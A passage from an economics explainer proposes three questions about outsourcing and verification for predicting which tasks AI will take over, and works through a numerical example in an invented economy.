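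Some of the data already exist. German social security records show each worker's occupation and employer's industry, so researchers could calculate what share of each occupation works for outside suppliers and compare that share with AI use. But these records cover occupations rather than tasks and miss work done abroad. The records that Chen and Stratton used track individual pieces of software work and the use of AI tools. If they also identified contractors, researchers could compare employees and contractors on the same kind of coding job. Neither source covers audits or calls to borrowers, where the buyer's checks are weakest.

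Even without such data, three questions about a task would remove many of the false leads.

| Question | Answer that makes AI a likelier replacement | Answer that makes it less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Why does the firm outsource it? | The supplier has better tools or more volume | The supplier pays lower wages, or the law requires an independent outsider |
| Who checks the result? | The firm's own staff, regularly | Nobody, unless something goes wrong |
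| How do they check it? | Against a record or with a program | By trusting the supplier's name or licence |

In the invented economy, suppose that 80 of the 200 outsourced tasks are physical services that firms contract out to save on wages, and AI takes over one of them. Another 50 are professional advice that clients can't judge, and AI takes over four. The other 70 are office tasks whose results the firm checks, and AI takes over 35. A founder who asked the three questions would keep only those 70. AI takes over half of them, compared with a fifth of all 200. But she would miss 65 of the 100 tasks that AI takes over, five more than if she had kept every outsourced task.

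To find more of them, she could also ask the last two questions about in-house work. Suppose employees already pass 100 of the 800 in-house tasks to one another, and the results are regularly checked against a record or by a program, as code is. Suppose also that AI takes over 40 of these 100. Her list would then have 170 tasks, and AI would take over 75 of them, or 44 percent. She would miss only 25 of the tasks AI takes over. In this example, the in-house tasks add 40 correct predictions, more than the 35 from contracts, and she could not have found them in outsourcing records.
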